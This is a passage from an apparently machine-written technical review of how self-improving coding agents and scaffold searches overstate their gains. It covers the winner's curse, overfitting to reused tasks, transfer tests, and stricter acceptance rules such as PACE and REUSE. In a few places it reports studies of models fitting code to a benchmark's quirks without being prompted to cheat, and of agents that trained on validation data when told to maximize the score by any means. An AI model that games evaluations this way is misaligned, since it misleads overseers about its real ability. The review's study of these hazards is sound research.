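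The retest score removes the bias only if it replaces the old score. Averaging the two scores leaves half of the excess if the tests are equally long. Keeping the higher score is worse, because it selects a maximum again.

Replacing the leader's score with its retest score can leave an agent that has not been retested at the top of the table. Suppose the leader among the 40 equal agents falls from 49% to 40% on its retest. The runner-up now leads with about 47%, a score that was also inflated by luck. The researchers have to retest that agent too, and continue until the top agent's score comes from a retest. If they retest several leaders and report the best of the new scores, that score has a smaller winner's curse, about 2.4 points for two equally good agents on the same 60 tasks.

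Because HGM gives more attempts to agents that look good, later results tend to correct a lucky start. An unlucky start may go uncorrected because HGM is less likely to test that agent again. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents solved their first ten tasks and then fell back quickly, and that the effect had almost disappeared after 50 attempts. Their explanation is that HGM runs many attempts in parallel and easy tasks finish sooner, so an agent's first results come disproportionately from easy tasks. Small samples can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent with a true score of 40% solves at least seven of ten tasks about 5% of the time, so about two of 40 such agents would be expected to do so.

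### A fresh test of the winner

The simplest remedy is to stop the search, choose one agent and test it again on new tasks. The new results were not used to choose the agent, so their errors average zero and only the ordinary standard error from random task sampling remains. Retesting on the old tasks would remove the luck of single attempts but not any overfitting to those tasks. At DGM's prices, 200 new SWE-bench attempts would cost about $1,200, or 5% of the search run's cost. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) builds this final test into its design by dividing each dataset into one part for informing the edits, another for deciding which agents to keep, and a third used only to score the chosen agents afterwards.

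### Shrinkage

If no money is left for new attempts, shrinkage can lower the winner's score by calculation. It moves every score towards the group mean:

$$\tilde\theta_j=\bar x+B\,(x_j-\bar x),\qquad B=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right).$$

Here x̄ is the mean of the measured scores, s² is their variance and σ² is the variance due to noise. If the scores vary no more than noise alone would make them vary, B is zero and every agent's estimated score is the group mean. Suppose 40 agents average 40% with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Then B is about 0.5, and the winner's measured score of 53% shrinks to an estimate of 46.5%.

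The formula treats the agents as draws from one bell curve, which fits a search archive badly. Weak early agents pull the mean down, and later agents inherit improvements from their parents, so the formula would shrink the score of a real breakthrough too far. Shrinking each agent's score towards those of its siblings or other recent agents makes more sense than using the whole archive, but the result then depends on which agents count as similar.

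### HGM's choice of a final agent

HGM has to choose among agents with very different amounts of testing. For an agent with S successes and F failures, Wang and colleagues start from the assumption that every true success rate is equally likely. The results turn this into a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test. They then choose the agent with the highest ε-th percentile:

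$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\text{Quantile}_{\varepsilon}\big[\text{Beta}(1+S_a,\;1+F_a)\big].$$

Iacob and colleagues give this form. The formula in the HGM preprint is for the cumulative probability below ε, which does not match the preprint's verbal description. Wang and colleagues set ε to 1, presumably meaning the 1st percentile, and Iacob and colleagues use the 5th.

| Record | Raw score | 5th percentile | 1st percentile |
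|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 53% | 43% |
| 36 of 60 | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 54% | 52% |

The rule sensibly ranks 120 successes in 200 attempts above 8 in 10, but it does not adjust for the number of agents being compared. If all agents have attempted the same number of tasks, it picks the one with the highest raw score. If the 40 equal agents from the earlier example each attempt a separate set of 60 tasks, a typical winner solves 32. Its 5th percentile is 43%, still above the true 40%, and its 1st percentile is about 38%. HGM's rule is a good way to avoid choosing an agent based on too few attempts, but the percentile is not a corrected estimate of the winner's ability.

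### Corrections that use stored results or a shortlist

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate the bias from the stored result of every agent on every task. They draw a random sample of m tasks, with replacement, from the original N and find the agent with the highest score on that sample. They then record how far that score exceeds the same agent's score on all N tasks. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and multiply it by √(m/N) to adjust for the difference between m and N tasks.

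On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which has 173 entries and 500 tasks, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues also checked the method by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method requires no new attempts, but it assumes a fixed pool of agents. It cannot detect edits that the search fitted to the tasks, and it works poorly if testing stopped after ten attempts for half of the agents in the archive.

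In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the choice of winner, which lets them calculate confidence intervals that account for that choice.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, deal with the case closest to a self-improvement run, in which a program has searched for better prompts. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search and tests all of them on a separate pool of tasks. It then splits the pool at random R times. In split r, one half of the tasks gives each candidate k a weight q_rk that rises smoothly with its score, and the other half gives a new score T_rk. The estimate is

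$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_k q_{rk}\,T_{rk}.$$

The method was tested with ten splits on mathematics and law questions, using eleven models and two search methods, random search and the prompt-optimising tool DSPy. The table gives the average deviation from a reference value, in percentage points. The middle column is for a simpler method that picks the best candidate on one half of the tasks and scores it on the other half.

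| | Winner's own score | Pick on one half, score on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column can include a real advantage as well as luck. The reference value is what SIREN's own weighting rule gives over 100,000 random splits. That rule blends the candidates instead of choosing one, and a single well-chosen prompt can be better than the blend. The difference between the first two columns is a clearer measure of luck. It is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in every row, which is probably a slight overestimate because choosing on half of the tasks picks somewhat worse prompts.

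This distinction can change whether an apparent improvement counts as real. For the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics, with DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the default prompt scored 19.6% and the winning prompt scored 21.4%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues count this improvement as an error because their reference value is 19.3%, below the default prompt's score. But the pick-and-score method gave 21.1%, so the improvement was probably real for anyone who would use only the best prompt.

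Researchers who run a self-improvement search normally keep one agent, so the pick-and-score version is more directly relevant to them than the blend. Both versions need results for the whole shortlist. Testing ten agents on 200 new SWE-bench tasks would cost about $11,700 at DGM's prices, roughly ten times as much as a fresh test of the winner alone.

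## Do the gains hold on tasks the search never used?

An agent that scored highest by luck tends to lose its lead when researchers run it again, even on the same tasks, but an agent overfitted to the search tasks loses its lead only on other tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute this overfitting to adaptive dependence, which means that the search uses earlier results on certain tasks to design later candidates, then tests them on those same tasks.

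### How reuse inflates a score

If an agent's design used no information from the search set S, its average score on S equals its true performance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}_S(a)\right]=U(a)\quad\text{if } a \text{ does not depend on } S.$$

DGM's starting agent meets this condition. Its descendants do not, because each edit responds to a failure on one of the search tasks.

Suppose, as a simple model, that no edit changes true performance, but each one raises the chance of success on some tasks and lowers it on others, typically by 10 percentage points. Averaged over 60 search tasks, the effect of an edit then has a standard deviation of 10/√60, or 1.3 points. A search that measured these effects exactly and kept every edit with a positive one would keep about half of them, and each would add about 1 point. If the effects add up, 20 proposed edits would raise performance on the search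 set by 10 points and leave true performance unchanged. Keeping only the best of the 20 would raise performance on the search set by 2.4 points. The excess from choosing the best edit grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the excess from reusing the search tasks can grow in proportion to the number of edits.

Noise limits overfitting to the search tasks. If each comparison uses one pass per agent over 60 tasks, its standard error is about 6 points, so the search in this example would keep edits almost at random. Each kept edit would add about 0.2 points on average, for a total of about 2 points after 20 proposals. A total score gives little information about which tasks an edit helps, but a model that reads a failure log has much more and can aim an edit at a particular task.

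DGM's diagnosis step uses such logs and the failed task's private tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding solutions would be an easy way to score well, but in their prompt they request an improvement that is not specific to any issue or repository. They also checked manually for memorised answers, and they point out that the improvements carry over to other tasks and models.

Inspecting the code can rule out copied answers, but it is a weak check for subtler fitting, so tests on new tasks are better evidence. A change to the editing tool may look general and still be in the archive only because it helped on a few Django tasks. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models driving a program search can write code fitted to a benchmark's particular settings without being prompted to cheat.

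### Scaffold search against repeated attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They began with an agent that had only a shell tool and used an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), to search for a better scaffold. They switched off the part of AHE that looks for ready-made scaffolds elsewhere, so any gain had to come from feedback on the tasks.

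They also tested whether the same amount of computing would help more if the agent used it to try each task several times. Each method got five attempts per task. They ran each method with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and averaged each result over two independent repeats. The table gives the average over the three models, in percent.

| Method | No unit tests available | Unit tests available | Unit tests, solved in any of five attempts |
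|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Scaffold search | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |

Comparing 82.0% with 69.7% exaggerates the advantage of repeated sampling. When unit tests are available, repeated sampling uses them to pick out a successful attempt, so 82.0% is the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries. The 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt with the evolved scaffold. The comparable figure for scaffold search is 79.0%, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

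The comparison is fairer without unit tests, when the agent itself chooses among its five attempts. It is also closer to ordinary use, where nobody has a hidden test to pick the right answer. Repeated sampling still scores 4.9 points higher. If a single pass over 89 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, as the SWE-bench figures imply, the standard error is 1.4 points for an average over three models and two repeats, and 2.0 points for the difference between two such averages. The lead is therefore about two and a half standard errors.

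Unlike repeated sampling, the search for a scaffold only has to be run once, and the scaffold it finds can be used on any number of later tasks, provided that it works on them. To test whether it does, Wang, Zhu and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 training tasks for the search, 10 validation tasks for choosing the best scaffold and 34 held-out test tasks.

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved scaffold | Held-out gain |
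|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 points |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 points |

With two passes over 34 tasks, the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini amount to about one attempt in 68. The same noise estimate gives the average gain a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the 95% range is roughly −6 to +6 points. Accounting for the choice of tasks would widen that range. The experiment rules out a held-out gain near DGM's 30 points, but not one of 4 or 5 points. A second search, using only Opus and twice the budget, lowered the held-out score by 0.3 points.

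The validation step was weak too. A single pass over 10 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so the choice among the evolved scaffolds was close to random and may have missed a better one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues' results support a milder claim than their conclusion that scaffold search is prone to severe overfitting. On the full benchmark, where the search used the same tasks that produced the score, the gain was only 2.1 points, about one standard error, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks. The edits from this search were also mostly sensible general advice, such as producing output early and copying fragile files before changing them, and they stopped the agent from finishing while required files were missing. The simplest explanation is that such edits barely affect these models on this benchmark, whether or not the search used the tasks. The same paper reports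 large gains from revising scaffolds on long games.

The equal-budget comparison also matters for DGM, because one of the changes Zhang and colleagues list added repeated sampling to the scaffold. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and another model chooses the best one. Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with weaker versions of the search and with hand-built agents, but not with the starting agent given the same number of attempts. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore come from using more computation on each task.

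### Moving the evolved agents elsewhere

The results for DGM and HGM are more encouraging. Their developers evolved agents on one set of tasks, then tested them on other benchmarks or with other language models. The standard errors below are calculated as if the two scores in each row were independent results on randomly drawn tasks. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would usually be somewhat more precise.

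| Agent and test | Tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM's SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 225, all new | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 | 3.8 |
| DGM's Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 200, all new | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| DGM's SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200, from the search | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 4.4 |
| DGM's SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 200, from the search | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 4.5 |
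| DGM's Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 225, mostly new | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| DGM's Polyglot agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 225, mostly new | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| HGM's agent on SWE-bench Lite | 207, all new | 34.8% | 40.1% | 5.3 | 4.7 |

The first row is the best evidence that DGM found improvements that carry over to other tasks. Its SWE-bench agent evolved on bug reports in Python projects, yet it solved 33 more Polyglot exercises than the starting agent, a gain of nearly four standard errors. The agent that evolved on Polyglot reached 30.7% on the full benchmark, only 1.8 points higher than the SWE-bench agent. The SWE-bench search therefore achieved most of the Polyglot search's gain without using any Polyglot tasks.

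The reverse test is inconclusive. A gain of 4.5 points is nine tasks out of 200, or about one standard error.

The largest gain in the table, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was measured on the same 200 tasks that had guided the search, so it shows that the edits work with another model but not that they work on other tasks. The starting agent solved 19% of the tasks with this model, slightly fewer than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could change a file only by overwriting the whole file, and DGM later added a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text. If the lack of such a tool was the main obstacle, a better model would have helped little until the search added one.

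On Polyglot, swapping the model removed nearly all of the improvement. The evolved agent gained 16.5 points on the full benchmark with o3-mini, the model used in the search. With the two Claude models it gained 1.2 and 1.3 points, or about three of the 225 tasks. Gains that small, with standard errors above 4 points, are no evidence that the improvements generalise across models, although Zhang and colleagues say these results suggest they do. The drop from 16.5 to 1.3 is about two and a half standard errors. The edits probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

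For HGM, Wang, Piękos and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 problems from the original SWE-bench. After they removed the 93 that are also in SWE-bench Verified, 207 remained that the search had never used. The evolved agent solved 11 more of these than the starting agent, a gain of 5.3 points. This gain is about one standard error in an unpaired comparison, or about 1.7 in a paired one if the agents disagreed on a fifth of the tasks. The gain on the search set was larger, at 8.2 points, but on both sets the evolved agent solved about 15% more problems than the starting agent.

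On all 300 problems, the starting agent scored 44.0% and the evolved agent 49.0%. Subtracting the results for the 207 new problems leaves the 93 overlapping ones, of which the starting agent solved 60 and the evolved agent 64, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. If the search had fitted the agent closely to its own tasks, this gain should have been larger than the gain on the new problems. It was slightly smaller, although 93 problems are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Wang, Piękos and colleagues also ran the evolved agent with the larger model GPT-5, and it scored 47.8% on the 207 new problems. They give no score for the starting agent with GPT-5, so this result doesn't show how much the search contributed.

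None of these tests can distinguish a better scaffold from one that uses more compute. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best should do better on almost any benchmark, so the gain from extra attempts would carry over to new tasks even if no other improvement did.

### Gains on both kinds of task, side by side

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on search tasks and held-out tasks for several search methods under the same conditions. One is the paper's own system, RuHarness, which revises its list of the agent's weaknesses as old failures disappear and new ones emerge. RuHarness uses a separate validation set to decide whether to keep an update, and the held-out tasks have no influence on the search.

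They repeated the search with three random seeds in two settings. One was knowledge work with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 60 search tasks and 50 held-out tasks. The other was software engineering with GLM-4.7-Flash, with 45 and 36. These are the average gains over the starting agent, in points, for the four methods that edit the whole scaffold:

| Method | Knowledge work, search tasks | Knowledge work, held-out tasks | Software engineering, search tasks | Software engineering, held-out tasks |
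|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 6.7 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| AHE | 3.9 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Self-Harness | 1.1 | 3.3 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| RuHarness | 7.8 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 |

On knowledge work, Meta-Harness gained only on the tasks it had searched on, a pattern consistent with overfitting. AHE gained more than twice as much on held-out tasks as on its search tasks. Overfitting to the search tasks cannot produce that pattern, so the cause must be luck or a difference between the two sets. The held-out set left more room for improvement, because the starting agent scored 38.0% on it and 51.1% on the search tasks.

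How much these contrasts mean depends on the noise. The standard deviations across seeds are mostly 1 to 3 points, which would give each gain a standard error of about 1 to 2 points. The gap between Meta-Harness's two gains on knowledge work would then be about three standard errors. But the scores vary suspiciously little between seeds. The starting agent's scores on 60 search tasks had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with the 4.3 expected from the SWE-bench figures. These tasks may give more repeatable results. If they don't, the three seeds landed close together by chance, each gain has a standard error of about 4 points, and the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. All seeds also used the same held-out tasks, so neither standard error accounts for chance in which tasks were held out.

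Meta-Harness also kept most of its gain in software engineering, so its failure on knowledge work does not mean the method always fails on held-out tasks. Chen and colleagues tested six methods with both models in five areas of work, using one search run for each combination. Across all combinations, the average gain was 5.6 points on both search and held-out tasks. Without RuHarness, which its own developers might have tuned more carefully, the average gain was 5.0 points on search tasks and 4.4 on held-out tasks.

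AHE gained nothing on held-out tasks in the Terminal-Bench experiment, but here it gained 5.0 points with one model and 4.6 with the other, averaged over the five areas. The two findings are compatible because the Terminal-Bench result had a margin of error of about 6 points. The models here were also much weaker. Their starting agents solved 44% and 25% of the held-out tasks, compared with 63% on Terminal-Bench, so there were more failures for a better scaffold to fix.

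### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Researchers worried about reusing test sets long before there were self-improving agents. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large checks from 2019. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, where entrants could see a public leaderboard but final rankings came from separate data. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

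Theory permits much worse. Suppose a search can learn about n test examples only through feedback that takes one of M possible forms. The search can then end in at most M different results, apart from randomness unrelated to the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every one of them is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. Bertran and colleagues apply this to a search that hears only whether each submission beat the best so far. With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can arrive through about 14 million different sequences of answers. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the possible error at that point is 4.7 points. For 60 examples, the same formula gives 43 points, which is more than the entire gain of DGM or SICA. And DGM's diagnosis model receives whole failure logs, not one bit per candidate.

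The formula gives a worst case, and real searches may stay far from it. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are usually short. A good recipe for training a model mostly combines familiar choices, so someone who knows the field needs only a few words to understand it. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

In a test of this idea, Claude Opus agents wrote and revised machine-learning code for eight datasets of tables, images, text and other data. After each change, an "explorer" agent saw only its score on a validation set. Another model then condensed the explorer's strategy into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to rebuild the result from that summary and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% or beat it. In a separate experiment, explorers that received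 one bit of feedback did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores. Their validation scores on the five classification datasets differed from scores on held-out data by at most 1.9 points.

The result changed when the explorers could see the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues told them to maximize the validation score by any means, and made overfitting easier on several datasets by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. Some explorers trained directly on the validation data. In 38 of 102 saved results, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out score. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of those 38 advantages. They also fell short in 6 of the 64 other cases, so the test produced few false positives.

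DGM falls between these two conditions, since its diagnosis model reads the details of individual tasks but has instructions to propose general improvements. Many of the resulting changes, such as editing by text replacement or choosing among several attempts, are easy to describe in a sentence. By this reasoning they should transfer, and the Polyglot result suggests that many did.

The size of the test set is a larger obstacle to applying these findings. Every validation set in the ordinary experiments had at least 5,000 examples, while a DGM candidate is tested on 60 to 200 tasks. In a somewhat smaller-scale experiment, Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and kept the best one whenever it improved the score on a fixed test set. Over 30 search runs with 2,000 test examples, the final gain was 7.0 points on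 held-out data and 0.43 points larger on the reused set. With 10,000 examples, the excess was 0.15 points. Both excesses include the effect of selecting changes that scored well by luck, as well as fitting to the test set.

If the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, it would be about 2.5 points with 60 examples. This is only a rough guide for coding agents, because the classification task has nothing like the luck involved in an agent's single attempt at a task, and the model proposing changes got its detailed feedback from a separate development set.

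Researchers could apply the reproduction test to scaffolds by giving a fresh coding agent the starting scaffold and a two-line summary of the evolved agent's changes, and asking it to rebuild them. They would then run the evolved and rebuilt scaffolds on the search set and on new tasks. If the evolved scaffold led only on the search set, its extra points probably came from fitting to those tasks. If it led on both, the summary left out something useful.

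## Can a run avoid keeping changes that only looked better?

A fresh test of the final agent corrects the final score, but it comes too late to help the search. By then the program has used noisy scores to decide dozens of times whether to keep a change, and has built later versions on its mistakes. Several groups have therefore proposed stricter rules for accepting a change. These rules reject most changes that only looked better, but on benchmarks of the usual size they also reject most real improvements.

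### Keep it if the score rose

A run usually keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. Each comparison is in effect a significance test with a very lenient threshold. In the earlier example of two equally good agents that disagree on 12 of 60 tasks, the candidate scores higher 39% of the time. Researchers who run many tests usually accept a false-positive risk of less than 5% in each. At 39% per comparison, 80 candidates that offer no real improvement would lead to about 31 false promotions.

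That figure assumes that the program retests the incumbent in every round. If the incumbent keeps its old score, a candidate has to beat the highest score so far. The latest of k equally good agents does so with probability 1/k, so 80 useless candidates produce about four false promotions (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/81), or slightly fewer because of ties. These promotions become rarer as the run goes on, so a plot of the incumbent's score looks like progress with diminishing returns even though no agent has improved.

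The usual rule also keeps some harmful changes. With 12 disagreements, it keeps 60% of changes that raise true performance by 3 points and 21% of those that lower it by 3 points. If a search proposes only these two kinds of change, it can still improve performance on average, provided it proposes fewer than about three harmful changes for each useful one.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found roughly this in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. They ran the usual rule for 30 rounds on two question-answering benchmarks and a programming benchmark, with two recent models and 200 validation examples. On 300 held-out examples, 45.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement. On average, a run fell 5 points below its earlier peak at some point but finished 23.6 points above its start. Some of the apparent failures and falls are probably noise, since a paired comparison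 on 300 examples has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two agents' results differ on a fifth of them.

### A betting test for each change

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, likens the usual rule to p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and reports whichever looks significant. PACE, the proposed replacement, makes each candidate win a betting game against the incumbent:

1. The program runs both agents on the same task.
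2. If both solve it or both fail, the program ignores the task.
3. If they disagree, the program multiplies a running score E, which starts at 1, by 1 + λ if the candidate won and by 1 − λ if the incumbent won.
4. As soon as E reaches 1/α, the program accepts the candidate.
5. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

With the paper's settings, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a win multiplies E by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the program accepts at 20. Suppose the candidate wins the first two disagreements, loses the third and wins the next eight:

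| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| E | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The program accepts after the eleventh disagreement. Without the loss, eight straight wins would have been enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

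The threshold of 20 limits the risk to 5%. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the disagreements, so the average multiplier is at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. E therefore averages at most 1 under any stopping rule. If E reached 20 in more than 5% of cases, stopping there would give an average above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. This result, Ville's inequality, allows the program to check E after every task and stop early. Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly until it succeeds would raise the error rate.

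The size of the bet limits what PACE can detect. One win and one loss together multiply E by 0.75, so E tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the true improvement must be more than 5.2 points for E to tend to grow. For a 3-point improvement, E tends to shrink, and adding tasks hardly helps. Smaller bets, or a mixture of bet sizes, would solve this but build up evidence more slowly.

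ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on grade-school math. Another language model proposed edits to the agent's prompt. Every decision to accept or reject an edit used the same 40 tasks. An accepted edit counted as false if it did not raise the score on a separate set of 120 audit tasks.

One experiment had five search runs per model and began with a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing that instruction was a large real improvement. Another had three search runs per model, offered no large improvement, and sampled the agent's answers at a temperature of 0.7. The "usual" columns show results under the rule of keeping any edit that raised the score.

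| Experiment | Model size | Edits kept per search run, usual | False, usual | Final change, usual | Edits kept per search run, PACE | Final change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No real gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 points |
| No real gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
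| No real gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points | 0.0 | 0 points |

When no real gain was available, the usual rule kept 13 to 21 edits per search run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. Many of these edits probably had no effect. All of the 3B model's kept edits were false, but its final score was the same as its starting score. The 0.5B model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across the three search runs. The 1.5B model's loss was smaller than its standard deviation of 7.0.

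PACE kept few edits in this experiment, but that is only weak evidence in its favour, because a rule that rejected every edit would have done as well. If the agents disagreed on eight of the 40 tasks, a candidate had to win all eight to be accepted. A conventional paired test also kept fewer than one edit per search run.

The planted improvement is a better test, but it was very large. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller one, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points. The usual rule gained 18, even though 17% of the edits it kept were false improvements.

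These experiments cover only prompt edits on small models from one family. Gao and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models and to edits of memory, routing and workflow as well as prompts. In five of their six combinations of model and benchmark, PACE accepted no false changes. Its average gain was 22.4 points, about a point less than the usual rule's.

### One error budget for the whole search run

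PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so testing 80 useless candidates at a 5% risk each could still produce four false promotions on average. The alternative is to limit the probability of even one false promotion in the whole run.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SGM, which divides δ, the total allowed risk of accepting a change that isn't a real improvement, among the tests. For example, the k-th test can receive δ/[k(k + 1)]. The first three tests then get a half, a sixth and a twelfth of δ, and all the shares together add up to δ. If δ is 5%, the tenth test gets about 0.045%. SGM also requires new random draws for each confirmation test. In one demonstration with an image classifier, SGM accepted a change that gained 11.9 points on the confirmation data. It rejected the next candidate, which scored 0.43 points better on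 the development data but 0.02 points worse on the confirmation data.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a similar shrinking budget to edits of an agent's scaffold, but does not prove that the combined system is safe when the agent generates its own edits. The live SWE-bench experiments omitted this acceptance test because it took too long, so they provide no evidence on how well it works. The reported gains of four and five tasks out of 52 also come from single evaluation passes.

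Dividing the risk among tests does not protect against candidates that the search has fitted to reused tasks. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, addresses this by withholding all evaluation-set scores and task results from the search. The search receives only which candidate, if any, REUSE accepted in each round. The search can use a separate development set without restriction.

Suppose the search proposes one candidate per round. Apart from randomness unrelated to the evaluation set, it has two possible second candidates, one if the first is accepted and one if it is rejected. The evaluation tasks could not have influenced either candidate in any other way, so an ordinary test is valid for each. REUSE therefore treats every candidate that could arise under any history of decisions as a separate test and gives each a share of the error budget.

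With K candidates per round, p acceptances can occur in the first t − 1 rounds in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways. At round t, each candidate receives the budget

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The binomial coefficient and the powers of K count the possible histories and candidates. The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) keep the total within α, no matter how long the search lasts.

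Half of each share pays for a sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If the candidate wins n₊ of M disagreements, the sign test computes the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well:

$$\pi=\Pr\left[\text{Binomial}\left(M,\tfrac12\right)\ge n_+\right].$$

REUSE accepts a change if π is at most δ/2. In the first round, with one candidate and α = 0.05, that limit is 0.00625. Winning 10 of 12 disagreements gives π = 0.019, which is too high, but winning 11 gives π = 0.003, which is low enough.

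### What REUSE achieved with thousands of test examples

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in the 200-round classification experiment described earlier. They used a held-out set of 50,000 examples to judge whether each accepted change was a real improvement. These are the totals over 30 search runs with 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Rule | Changes kept | False promotions | Average final gain | Overstatement on the reused set |
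|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scored higher | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Parent drawn from the top four in the archive | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| DGM-style choice of parent | 193 | 34 (17.6%) | 3.89 points | 0.06 points |
| 5% test for each candidate, as in PACE | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Error budget split evenly over all tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
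| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

REUSE made no false promotions, while the simplest rule made 75, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.89 points. Their final gains were still practically the same, so the false promotions did little harm to the final result. The reused set overstated the final gain by less than half a point under every rule.

REUSE's high gain depended on its development set of 20,000 examples. The search accumulated improvements on that set and tested a candidate on the evaluation set only about four times per search run. The accepted changes were therefore few but large, averaging 2.2 points each, compared with 0.5 points for the simplest rule. In a variant that tested one candidate on the evaluation set every round, REUSE accepted only one change per run instead of about three. The rule that split the budget evenly was at the same disadvantage because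 it tested every small step.

Sun and colleagues also weakened the screening on the development set so that bad candidates would get through. Over ten search runs with 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent. Without the sign test, the search wrongly promoted six candidates. The final performance of the two versions did not differ significantly.

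### How large must an improvement be?

Sun and colleagues derive the smallest true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect. If the agents disagree on a share d of the n evaluation tasks, it is approximately

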